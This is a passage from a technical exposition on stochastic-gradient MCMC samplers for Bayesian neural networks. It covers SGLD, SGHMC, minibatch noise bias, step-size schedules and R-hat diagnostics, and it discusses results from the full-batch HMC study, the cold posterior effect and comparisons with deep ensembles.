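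The factor $N/n$ corrects for the batch size. The full likelihood gradient is a sum over $N$ examples, and the sum over a random batch of $n$ is on average a fraction $n/N$ of it. With batches of 100 from CIFAR-10, the factor is 500. Without it, the likelihood would have only as much influence as if the dataset held 100 images, and the samples would stay far too close to the prior. The prior term needs no factor because every step includes it in full.

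Most deep-learning software averages the loss over a batch, so the likelihood part of the update is an ordinary training step with learning rate $\epsilon N$. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.1 corresponds to $\epsilon = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the injected noise then moves each weight by about 0.002 per step.

The minibatch gradient is the full gradient plus a random error with mean zero and covariance $V$. For a single weight, this error adds variance $\epsilon^2 V$ to each step, while the injected noise adds $2\epsilon$. Over one unit of time the chain takes $1/\epsilon$ steps, so the gradient noise accumulates to a variance of $\epsilon V$ and the injected noise to 2, whatever the step size. As the step size goes to zero, the gradient noise therefore vanishes and the chain follows the Langevin equation.

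A run with shrinking steps begins much like stochastic gradient descent, while gradient noise dominates, and becomes a sampler without any change to the update rule. Welling and Teh advise collecting samples only once the ratio of the two variances, $\epsilon V/2$, is far below 1 in every direction. They tested the method on a two-parameter model with 100 data points and a two-peaked posterior. With one data point per batch and 10,000 passes over the data, the samples reproduced both peaks accurately.

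### How much minibatch noise widens the posterior

The standard normal target shows what happens at a fixed step size. Let the gradient noise be Gaussian with variance $s^2$. The update becomes $w_{k+1} = (1-\epsilon)\,w_k$ plus independent noise of variance $2\epsilon + \epsilon^2 s^2$, so the stationary variance satisfies

$$v = (1-\epsilon)^2 v + 2\epsilon + \epsilon^2 s^2, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad v = \frac{1 + \epsilon s^2/2}{1 - \epsilon/2}.$$

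At $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 20$, the variance is 2.1, compared with 1.053 for exact gradients, while the true variance is 1. An interval based on the samples' standard deviation is therefore about 45% too wide. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ the variance falls to 1.01, but the chain then needs about 2,000 steps per independent sample.

When the model fits the data and the posterior is roughly Gaussian, the gradient noise variance $s^2$ is about $N/n$ divided by the posterior variance, under Welling and Teh's approximations. On the standard normal target, $s^2 = 20$ therefore corresponds to batches holding 5% of the data. Batches of 100 from 50,000 give $s^2 \approx 500$, and the chain at $\epsilon = 0.1$ would have a variance of about 27.

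Keeping the error to 5% in that case requires $\epsilon \approx 0.0002$ and about 10,000 steps per independent sample, or 20 passes over the data. Full gradients achieve the same accuracy with $\epsilon \approx 0.1$ and about 20 steps, also 20 passes. On this target, minibatches save no computation once the chain is sampling. Welling and Teh reach the same conclusion from a rougher estimate that crossing the posterior takes on the order of $N/n$ steps. Minibatches do save computation earlier, when the weights are still far from any region of high probability and a crude gradient is good enough to get there.

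Another option is to count the gradient noise as part of the noise that the sampler needs. Ma and colleagues give a general minibatch update that does this. For Langevin dynamics, it injects noise of variance $2\epsilon - \epsilon^2 \hat V$, where $\hat V$ is an estimate of $V$. In the example with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 20$, the two terms are equal, so the sampler injects nothing and the variance returns to 1.053. With a larger step or a noisier gradient, the minibatch noise alone exceeds the $2\epsilon$ that the sampler needs. For a large network, only the diagonal of $V$ is practical to use, as with $D$, and it changes as the weights move.

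### Step-size schedules

To make the bias disappear altogether, Welling and Teh let the step size shrink during the run under two conditions that they took from stochastic optimisation:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \epsilon_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \epsilon_k^2 < \infty.$$

The standard conditions on the step sizes are $\sum_k \epsilon_k = \infty$ and $\sum_k \epsilon_k^2 < \infty$. The first sum is the total time the chain simulates, which must be infinite for the chain to reach every region from any starting point. The second condition keeps the total variance from gradient noise finite. The schedule $\epsilon_k = a(b+k)^{-\gamma}$ with $0.5 < \gamma \le 1$ satisfies both.

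The shrinking step size slows the chain down. With $\gamma = 0.55$, doubling the simulated time eventually takes 4.7 times as many steps. Late samples lie close together and add little new information, so Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size when they average. They also suggest holding the step size constant once it is small enough, which keeps the chain moving but leaves a small permanent bias.

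In 2020, Zhang and colleagues instead used cyclical step sizes, which start large, shrink, and then jump back up, many times in one run. According to *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025), the large steps are meant to carry the chain to new regions and the small ones to sample accurately there, but moving between peaks still typically takes many updates.

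### Momentum needs friction

Putting minibatch gradients into Hamiltonian dynamics causes a worse failure. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, treat the gradient noise in the momentum update as a diffusion of strength $B = \epsilon V/2$:

$$dw = M^{-1} r\,dt, \qquad dr = -\nabla U(w)\,dt + \sqrt{2B}\,dB_t,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. The noise has no matching friction, so these equations do not fit Ma and colleagues' recipe. Chen and colleagues prove that $\exp(-H)$ is no longer stationary. Hamiltonian motion preserves the entropy of the cloud of copies, noise increases it, and nothing in the equations reduces it again, so the cloud keeps spreading.

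With $M = 1$, the average energy grows by $B$ per unit of time for each weight. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the target is the standard normal, the gradient noise has variance 4 and the step size is 0.1, so $B = 0.2$. After 15,000 steps, or 1,500 time units, the average energy has risen by 300, while the correct average is 1.

Drawing a fresh momentum every 50 steps, as in HMC, stops the runaway growth, but the sampler still does not sample from the target distribution. For the standard normal with these settings, the variance of $w$ settles at about 2.1 instead of 1. Chen and colleagues saw a similar failure on a target with two peaks, where the naive sampler's density was far from the true one unless they added a Metropolis–Hastings correction.

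Their repair is friction, which gives stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC):

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \epsilon M^{-1} r_k, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - \epsilon \nabla \tilde U(w_{k+1}) - \epsilon C M^{-1} r_k + \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; 2(C - \hat B)\,\epsilon\right).$$

Here $\nabla \tilde U$ is the minibatch gradient with the same $N/n$ factor, $C$ is the user-chosen friction, and $\hat B$ is an estimate of $B$. If $\hat B = B$, the injected noise and gradient noise have combined strength $C$, matching the friction, and the continuous dynamics have the right stationary distribution. Fearnhead and colleagues explain that friction also makes past gradient errors fade geometrically. With $M = 1$ and $\epsilon C = 0.1$, an error in the momentum shrinks to 35% of its original size after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.

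Without its noise terms, SGHMC is stochastic gradient descent with momentum coefficient $1 - \epsilon C$. Chen and colleagues therefore use settings from ordinary momentum training, such as $\epsilon C = 0.1$ or 0.01.

Many users set $\hat B = 0$ because they cannot estimate $B$ well. The noise then has strength $C + B$ while the friction is $C$, so the chain samples from $\exp(-H/T)$ with $T = 1 + B/C$. With $B = 0.2$, a friction of 0.2 doubles the variance of a Gaussian posterior, while a friction of 2 increases it by only 10%. But momentum persists for a time of about $1/C$, so raising the friction from 0.2 to 2 shortens that time from about 5 units to 0.5.

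### Betancourt's objection

Betancourt (2015) bases an objection on that trade-off in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*. HMC scales to many dimensions because its long trajectories follow contours of equal energy, and because a smaller step always brings the numerical path closer to the true one. Adding friction means losing the long trajectories, and Betancourt argues that when subsampling is used without friction, reducing the step size no longer controls the error.

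If a whole trajectory uses one batch, the simulation follows the potential energy of that batch instead of the full dataset, and reducing the step size does not help. Drawing a new batch at every step partly averages out the errors. A trajectory of $L$ steps then follows the average of $L$ batch gradients, and its error disappears only when that average equals the full gradient. Shorter steps over the same duration reduce the error, but only because they use more batches.

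Betancourt tested the one-batch version on Gaussian posteriors of growing dimension and measured accuracy by the average probability that a full-data Metropolis step would accept the result. With full gradients, he could keep this probability steady by tuning the step size, but with subsampling it collapsed as the dimension grew. The test is strict because it adds up the energy errors of all coordinates, and a predictive average may tolerate an error that makes every proposal fail. He concluded that subsampling works when the data are highly redundant relative to the complexity of the model. Networks with millions of weights and 50,000 training images do not clearly meet this condition.

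Betancourt also found that the errors cancel to leading order if the trajectory runs through all the batches in order and then in reverse. Suppose two batches have gradient errors of $+a$ and $-a$. The sequence $+a, -a, -a, +a$ gives the puck four kicks that sum to zero. Their effects on its position also cancel, since $4 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 0$ when each kick is weighted by the number of steps remaining. The alternating sequence $+a, -a, +a, -a$ leaves a displacement of $2a$. He saw no computational savings in the reversed sweep, because it uses all the data and behaves like one long step of a full-gradient integrator.

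### Omitting the Metropolis–Hastings correction

Another way to remove the bias is to bring back the accept-or-reject test but apply it only occasionally. *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin, 2021) shows that this is impossible for SGHMC. Each step computes a new momentum $r'$ and then moves the position by $\epsilon M^{-1} r'$. The reverse step would have to end with the old momentum $r$, so it would move the position back by $\epsilon M^{-1} r$. These displacements match only if $r = r'$, which has probability zero because every step adds fresh noise. The reverse move therefore has zero density, and the acceptance probability is zero for every step size.

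They recommend an integrator that partly refreshes the momentum, takes a leapfrog step and partly refreshes the momentum again. Its path is reversible, and its acceptance probability depends only on the energy error of the leapfrog step. A chain can follow minibatch gradients for ten passes over the data, use one more pass to decide whether to accept the result, and still have the exact posterior as its stationary distribution. However, if the energy error has grown over those ten passes, the chain is likely to reject the result and lose all ten passes of progress. Schedules that are not symmetric in time, including the popular cosine decay, again give zero acceptance.

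Sommer and Rügamer argue that the accept-reject correction is not worthwhile for neural networks, because acceptance rates are so low that the chain yields few distinct samples. They hold that, with a sufficiently small step size, bad starting points and too few samples usually cause larger errors than step-size bias. They prioritize running many parallel chains that start from trained networks.

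Arithmetic supports part of this. An estimate of a Gaussian variance from 10 independent samples has a standard error of about 45%, much larger than a step-size bias of 5%. With 1,000 samples the standard error is 4.5%, and the bias is no longer negligible. Adding chains reduces the sampling error but not the bias, which all chains share. A chain with twice the correct variance is visibly wrong even with 10 samples, so the argument holds only if the step is small enough.

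Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin measured the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rate for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and found it close to 1 only at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, far below typical practice. A chain with such small steps would barely move, which makes a strict Metropolis–Hastings correction unattractive. The measurement also suggests that the step-size error of ordinary runs is not small in terms of total energy, though how much of it affects the predictions is a separate question. Sommer and Rügamer cite this work in support of omitting the correction, although Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin call on researchers to "demand correctness from our samplers" and to track acceptance rates.

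Without acceptance rates, users need some other way to tell whether a step is too large. Coullon, South and Nemeth (2021), in *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, use the Stein discrepancy, which relies on an identity that holds only for the target. For any suitable vector-valued function $\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\nabla U(w)^\top \phi(w) + \nabla \cdot \phi(w)\right] = 0$$

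when $w$ follows the target. With a standard normal target and $\phi(w) = w$, the left side is $1 - \mathbb{E}[w^2]$, so the chain with variance 2.1 gives $-1.1$ and exposes itself. The discrepancy takes the worst case over a whole class of functions. Their procedure gives many combinations of step and batch size a short run each, keeps the best third, triples the running time and repeats. They concede that for very large networks calibration error on held-out data is a more practical criterion, but tuning for calibration no longer tests whether the samples follow the posterior.

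### Recent minibatch samplers

Since 2025 several groups have changed the sampler itself so that gradient noise does less damage. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, move every weight by exactly $+\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ or $-\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at each step. The minibatch gradient $\hat g_i$ for weight $i$ only tilts the odds:

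$$P\left(\text{move by } \pm\sqrt{2\epsilon}\right) = \frac{1}{2} \mp \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2}}\;\hat g_i.$$

The average move of weight $i$ is $-\epsilon \hat g_i$, as in SGLD, and its squared move is always $2\epsilon$, regardless of the gradient noise. The stationary variance on a standard normal target is therefore exactly 1. Gradient noise still affects the sampler through correlations between the moves of different weights.

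The formula gives valid probabilities only while $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}\,|\hat g_i| \leq 1$, so Mensch and colleagues clip the gradient beyond that limit. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 20$, the limit is one standard deviation of the gradient noise, so clipping happens in about a third of the steps. Clipping weakens the pull towards the centre and raises the variance to about 1.5, still better than the 2.1 of SGLD.

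Their tests on small problems agree with this. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions, from the true posterior of a linear model with 20 weights and 1,000 data points. At their larger step size and batches of 64, the divergence was 0.165 for the lattice sampler and 0.838 for SGLD. With the full dataset in every batch, it was 0.058 for both. On a logistic regression with 31 weights, the lattice sampler did better at the largest and smallest of three step sizes, but SGLD did better at the middle one for all batches of 8 or more, so the claim that the new sampler "consistently outperforms" is too strong. Their experiment with a language model sampled only the weights of a small classifier on top of frozen features.

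A sampler can also make use of the noise. In microcanonical Langevin dynamics the weights move at constant speed, and the state holds a unit vector $u$ for the direction of travel:

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(-\frac{\nabla U(w)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of any push that lies along $u$, so gradients and noise can turn the path but cannot speed it up. Noise cannot pump in energy, and no friction is necessary. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, drop the injected noise and let the minibatch gradients supply the randomness.

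In continuous time, this method leaves the target distribution unchanged if the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, but they prove that uneven noise shifts the stationary distribution. Real gradient noise is very uneven. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates have very different scales, their measure of squared bias was 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with noise that varied in strength across coordinates, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. Rescaling each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise reduced the bias to 0.038. Some bias remains because the rescaling changes with position and they omit the derivative terms that would correct for this, which are the same kind of terms as $\Gamma$ in Ma and colleagues' recipe.

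Large networks needed a further safeguard, a step-size controller. The exact dynamics conserve energy, so a change in energy indicates numerical error. The controller adjusts the step size by 2% at a time in response to this error and undoes any step whose error is in roughly the worst 2%. This rule has no random acceptance step and does not make the sampler exact. On a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million weights, the sampler performs about as well as cyclical SGLD.

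Symmetric minibatch splitting uses the forward-and-backward sweep through the batches that Betancourt had dismissed as saving no computation. Paulin and colleagues (2025) combine these sweeps with Langevin dynamics, so that the batches' errors cancel within a double pass and the noise comes from the Langevin dynamics, at a strength the user controls. Sommer and Rügamer report that the method beat a strong optimisation baseline in likelihood and calibration on a CIFAR-10 network with 73 million weights. This does not settle Betancourt's question of whether the sweeps sample more efficiently than full gradients would, because the baseline was not a full-gradient sampler.

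Kim and colleagues leave the sampler alone and change the coordinates. They write each weight matrix as a product $W = PVQ$ and sample the three factors. The network computes the same kind of function, and after sampling the factors multiply back into one matrix, so prediction costs no more than before. In the simplest case a weight $w = pv$ has two scalar factors. If both follow the negative gradient of $U$, then

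$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -(p^2 + v^2)\,U'(w),$$

so the weight moves eight times as fast at $p = v = 2$ and half as fast at $p = v = 0.5$. The matrix version also mixes directions, like a preconditioner that depends on position. Kim and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the distance between successive samples grows with the number of factors. A larger bound does not force larger moves, but they measured larger distances as well, and test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 13.3% with SGHMC to 12.1%.

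The factors need extra memory and computation during sampling, though for $3 \times 3$ convolutions they add only about 22% more parameters. They can also change the target, because if the modeller gives each factor its own Gaussian prior, the prior on the product is not Gaussian. The product of three independent standard normal variables has variance 1 but a fourth moment of 27, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so it puts more probability near zero and in the far tails. In a wide layer each weight is a sum of many such products, which weakens the effect on a single weight. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the different prior rather than from faster mixing.

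## How well weight-space samplers explore real networks

Mixing is how quickly a chain of samples comes to represent the whole target distribution. On the toy targets of the previous sections, comparing a histogram of the samples with the true density makes poor mixing obvious. No such density is available for a large network, so practitioners start several chains from different points and check whether their samples agree.

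### The R-hat diagnostic

The standard check is R-hat, written $\hat R$, which Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced in 1992. It applies to one number at a time, such as a single weight or the probability of "cat" for one test image. Run $M$ chains of $N$ samples each. Let $W$ be the average variance of that number within a chain, and let $V$ be the variance of the $M$ chain means. The version that Izmailov and colleagues use simplifies to

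$$\hat R = \frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{M+1}{M}\,\frac{V}{W}.$$

If every chain samples the same distribution, the chain means nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. For three long chains, $\hat R$ reaches the common threshold of 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chain means is a little over a quarter of the standard deviation within a chain.

A large $\hat R$ proves that the chains have not mixed, but chains that have not mixed can also give a small $\hat R$. For example, on the energy with two valleys at $\pm 1$ and a barrier of height 20, three chains that start in random valleys and stay there give an $\hat R$ above 200 unless they all start in the same valley. That happens with probability one quarter, and $\hat R$ is then about 1 although the chains have missed half the distribution.

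Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so two chains can make the same predictions with different weights. Sommer and Rügamer therefore consider the convergence diagnostic $\hat R$ on weights uninformative for neural networks. They also warn that $\hat R$ on predictions can favour chains that are misleadingly similar.

### The full-batch HMC study

In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues tried to get as close to the true weight posterior as computing power allowed. They ran HMC with full-dataset gradients and the Metropolis–Hastings correction on 512 TPU devices, Google's chips for machine learning. They sampled the weights of ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer image classifier, on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, and of a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, on IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. ResNet-20-FRN uses filter response normalisation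 (FRN) instead of batch normalisation, because batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch and so leaves the likelihood poorly defined.

Izmailov and colleagues set the trajectory length to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the weight prior. On a Gaussian target with that standard deviation, a trajectory of this length makes a quarter turn and gives independent samples. For the image network, each sample took about an hour and 70,248 leapfrog steps, each a full pass over the data. They ran three chains, each with 50 warm-up iterations and 240 samples, which took about 61 million passes in total. This is impractical for ordinary training, and they meant the samples as a reference for methods that need less computation.

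On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1, and on IMDB about 98% did. Most individual weights were also below 1.1, but some had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains were sampling different distributions over weights. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Izmailov and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the space of predictions.

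This conclusion is too generous, since 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities failed the test. Their comparison of one chain with the other two combined also suggests this. The predicted class was the same for 94.0% of the test images, and the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities, averaged 0.074. On CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur, agreement fell to 86.0% and the distance rose to 0.133.

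If the samples are independent, sampling noise alone cannot explain the second distance. With 240 samples on one side and 480 on the other, noise would produce an expected distance of at most about 0.095, which occurs when all ten classes are equally likely and each sample is certain of one class. Either the samples within a chain are strongly correlated or the chains cover different parts of the posterior, and both mean incomplete mixing.

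Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, also conclude that even state-of-the-art inference with impractical amounts of computation does not represent the posterior faithfully. In a small regression network, they found that using HMC to sample only the first hidden layer, with all other weights fixed at trained values, represented uncertainty as well as sampling all the weights and took about a seventh of the time. Across eight datasets and four inference methods, they found no systematic benefit from treating every weight as random. A good predictive score is therefore weak evidence that a sampler has explored the weight posterior.

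The HMC runs also give some evidence on whether samplers can do without the Metropolis–Hastings correction. Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 at several step sizes without the correction. Raising the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 22%, but test log-likelihood fell only from −0.331 to −0.341. At $5 \times 10^{-4}$ it fell to −0.895. For this network, predictions changed little at a step size where the correction would have rejected most proposals. They became much worse at the largest step, but the acceptance rate, still 12.5%, did not clearly mark that limit.

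### How close the cheaper methods came

Izmailov and colleagues compared the HMC predictions with those of several methods that need less computation, using the same network. Their deep ensemble averaged the predictions of 50 networks, each trained separately from random starting weights. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. In the table below, agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class, and the HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

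| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% |
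| SGHMC with cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

SGLD and the deep ensemble are about equally far from HMC. On CIFAR-10, their total variation distances from HMC are 0.110 and 0.115 respectively, although the paper's text describes the ensemble as closer. Sampling with cyclical step sizes came closest, but still differed from HMC on one test image in fourteen. A deep ensemble has no sampling step, so its near-tie with SGLD suggests that averaging over many different networks contributed more to the match with HMC than SGLD's noise did.

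HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, but not the best calibration. On CIFAR-10, the SGD network was very overconfident, while every other method, including HMC, was somewhat underconfident. Deep ensembles and variational inference were the best calibrated. SGLD and a preconditioned SGHMC had calibration curves closer to HMC's, and so were similarly underconfident. On IMDB, a chain of 80 samples reached an accuracy of 86.6%, a log-likelihood of −0.311 and an ECE of 0.029.

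HMC was only slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853. On photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853, but a specialised detector scored 0.991.

On corrupted images, surprisingly, HMC's 720 samples were no more accurate than one SGD network and about eight points less accurate than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect on a small network for handwritten digits with added noise. At one noise level, the SGD network got nearly 60% right and a single HMC sample about 20%. They argue that each HMC sample fits the training data less well than an SGD solution does, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. The gap closed when they sampled a much sharper distribution, at a temperature of $10^{-3}$. An approximate sampler may therefore score well on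 corrupted data because it fails to match the posterior.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the scale of the Gaussian weight prior mattered little. Across a wide range of variances, every setting beat SGD on both datasets, although very small variances hurt performance. They suggest that a broad prior favours individually overconfident networks and that averaging their predictions corrects this. For some test images, successive HMC samples gave the true label a probability near 1 and then near 0. On IMDB, replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed logistic prior improved the log-likelihood from −0.311 to −0.304 and the ECE from 0.029 to 0.024. They conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the weight prior does.

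### The cold posterior effect

A year before the HMC study, Florian Wenzel and colleagues had cast doubt on the weight posterior. They sampled weights from the tempered density, proportional to $\exp(-U/T)$, and found that networks predicted much better at temperatures below 1 than at $T = 1$, the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. The networks sampled at $T = 1$ did worse than a single network trained with SGD. Setting $T = 0.1$ is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. If the model were right and the sampler accurate, this should make predictions worse on average, so the finding suggested that the prior or the likelihood was wrong.

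Sampler error is one possible explanation. Minibatch noise without matching friction makes SGHMC sample too warm a distribution, and lowering the temperature could simply undo this error. Izmailov and colleagues found some support for this on the film reviews. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code with default settings, they got an accuracy of 85.5% and an NLL of 0.35 at $T = 1$, compared with the published 81% and 0.45. They then ran HMC, which has no minibatch noise, at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and log-likelihood were best at $T = 1$, and only the ECE improved slightly at lower temperatures.

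On CIFAR-10, however, they reproduced the effect with the same code, and there the decisive factor was data augmentation, the practice of showing the network randomly altered copies of each image during training. Their results with the minibatch sampler of Wenzel and colleagues were:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
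| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps with augmentation and hurts without it, under both kinds of normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that augmentation gives the network more data than the likelihood counts. If augmentation made each image worth ten independent ones, the correct posterior would count each image ten times, which is roughly what a temperature of 0.1 does.

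They call the cold posterior effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation", but it still matters because the best result in the table combines augmentation with a cold posterior. Anyone who wants the benefit of augmentation has to lower the temperature or write down a likelihood that accounts for the altered copies of the training data.

Sommer and Rügamer also credit later work, by Bachmann and colleagues and by Kapoor and colleagues in 2022, with tracing much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of classification likelihood. Under the usual likelihood, the loss is only 0.22 when a network gives a correct training label a probability of 0.8, as if one label in five could be wrong. CIFAR-10's labels are far more accurate than that. A modeller who knows this has more confidence in the labels than the likelihood encodes, and cooling is a crude way of adding that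 confidence to the model.

How much cooling helps also depends on how a method approximates the posterior. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, tested several methods across temperatures on the film reviews, using a CNN-LSTM with 2.7 million weights. Gaussian approximations did much better below $T = 1$. SGHMC did only very slightly better at lower temperatures, and it clearly beat ordinary training. A Gaussian centred on one peak can put much of its mass on weights that fit the data badly, and cooling pulls that mass back towards the peak.

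### Parallel chains from trained networks

If chains rarely travel between peaks, one remedy is to start them at different peaks. Duffield and colleagues point out that a deep ensemble is a set of parallel SGHMC chains at temperature zero, since SGHMC without its noise is gradient descent with momentum. Restoring the noise lets each ensemble member also explore around its own peak. In a two-dimensional example with several peaks, the ensemble found all the peaks but not the spread within them, a single SGHMC chain explored one peak well, and parallel SGHMC chains found all the peaks and explored around each.

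Parallel chains are asymptotically unbiased only if each chain runs long enough that its samples no longer depend on where it started. With short chains, the share of samples from each peak of the posterior reflects how often training ended there. Suppose that one peak holds 90% of the posterior mass and gives a photograph a 0.9 probability of being a cat, while the other holds 10% and gives it 0.1. The true predictive average is 0.82. If training ends at each peak equally often and the chains never cross between them, the chains' average is 0.5.

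The largest direct comparison with deep ensembles comes from Sommer and colleagues, who tested their microcanonical sampler against older samplers in 2026. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights, with eight chains or ensemble members. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs in ten classes, they used a vision transformer with 22 million weights and four chains or members. Log-likelihood is averaged over test images. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Like log-likelihood, it reflects both accuracy and calibration.

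| Network | Method | Log-likelihood | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 89.95% | 0.155 |
| ResNet-18 | SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.04% | 0.139 |
| ResNet-18 | Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.40% | 0.126 |
| ResNet-18 | Microcanonical | −0.260 | 91.35% | 0.126 |
| Vision transformer | Deep ensemble | −0.986 | 76.88% | 0.337 |
| Vision transformer | SGHMC | −0.784 | 75.78% | 0.344 |
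| Vision transformer | Cyclical SGLD | −0.782 | 76.38% | 0.333 |
| Vision transformer | Microcanonical | −0.771 | 77.32% | 0.311 |

Every sampler beat the ensemble on log-likelihood. The largest gain on ResNet-18 was 0.044, so the true label typically received about 4% more probability. On the transformer, the gain was 0.215, or about 24% more probability. The accuracy results are less clear. On the transformer, SGHMC and cyclical SGLD had lower accuracy and AUROC than the ensemble. The microcanonical sampler's 0.4-point lead on the transformer could be chance, since the test set had only a few thousand images.

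The comparison also gave the samplers one advantage, since they averaged 800 networks at prediction time (100 from each ResNet-18 chain) while the ensemble averaged eight. Temperature scaling, which was not applied to the ensemble, might have closed part of the gap in log-likelihood.

On ResNet-18, the best single chain reached 88.6% accuracy, below the 89.2% of a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network. But the Laplace approximation's log-likelihood was −0.453, much worse than the chain's −0.355 and slightly worse than an ordinary network's −0.439.

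The samplers were also sensitive to step size, and the table gives each one at a well-chosen setting. On the transformer, raising the microcanonical sampler's initial step from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered its log-likelihood from −0.771 to −1.059 and its accuracy to 70.2%, both worse than the ensemble's. SGHMC also did worse than the ensemble at large steps. On a small language model with 10.8 million weights, its perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL) was 4.26 at its best step size, compared with 4.45 for the ensemble, but rose to 10.9 with steps ten times larger.

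### Sampling near one solution

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, gave up on exploring the whole posterior. They first trained a network and averaged its weights over the last five passes through the data, a technique called stochastic weight averaging that tends to find flat regions. Around the averaged weights $w^*$ they sampled from

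$$\pi^*(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-U(w) - \frac{\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

with $\rho \approx 0.14$ and a hard limit of $6\rho$ on how far any weight could move. The extra term works like a second Gaussian prior centred on a solution that the data have already chosen. It keeps the chain in a region where the energy is smooth enough for the sampler to work well.

Four chains from each of 16 trained solutions gave $\hat R$ values close to 1. This is a much weaker test than the one in the HMC study, because each group of four chains started near the same point and the penalty held them there. The test also measured $\hat R$ on the average training loss, which can be the same for chains that make different predictions. The result is evidence of good mixing within one small region, but it gives no information about the rest of the posterior.

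The predictions nevertheless improved. Paulin and colleagues trained 64 networks for each of three tasks: recognising clothing (Fashion-MNIST), telling blond from brown hair (Celeb-A) and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Ensembles of sampled networks were slightly more accurate than equally large ensembles of trained or weight-averaged networks, and clearly better in NLL and adaptive calibration error (ACE), a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Sampling took 40 passes over the data and training took 20. On Fashion-MNIST, SGHMC and its cyclical version, which aimed at the whole posterior from the same starting points, did worse than the localised samplers, so at this budget exploring one region properly worked better than trying to reach others.

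The largest network sampled in full in these comparisons is a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10. According to Sommer and Rügamer's summary of Paulin and colleagues' results, the localised sampler had an NLL of 0.31 and an ACE of 0.005, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for stochastic weight averaging. ACE measures calibration separately from accuracy, so the lower ACE is more direct evidence of better calibration than the Brier scores for ResNet-18. But the calibration error with stochastic weight averaging was only 1.4 percentage points, so most of the drop in NLL must have come from something other than average calibration.

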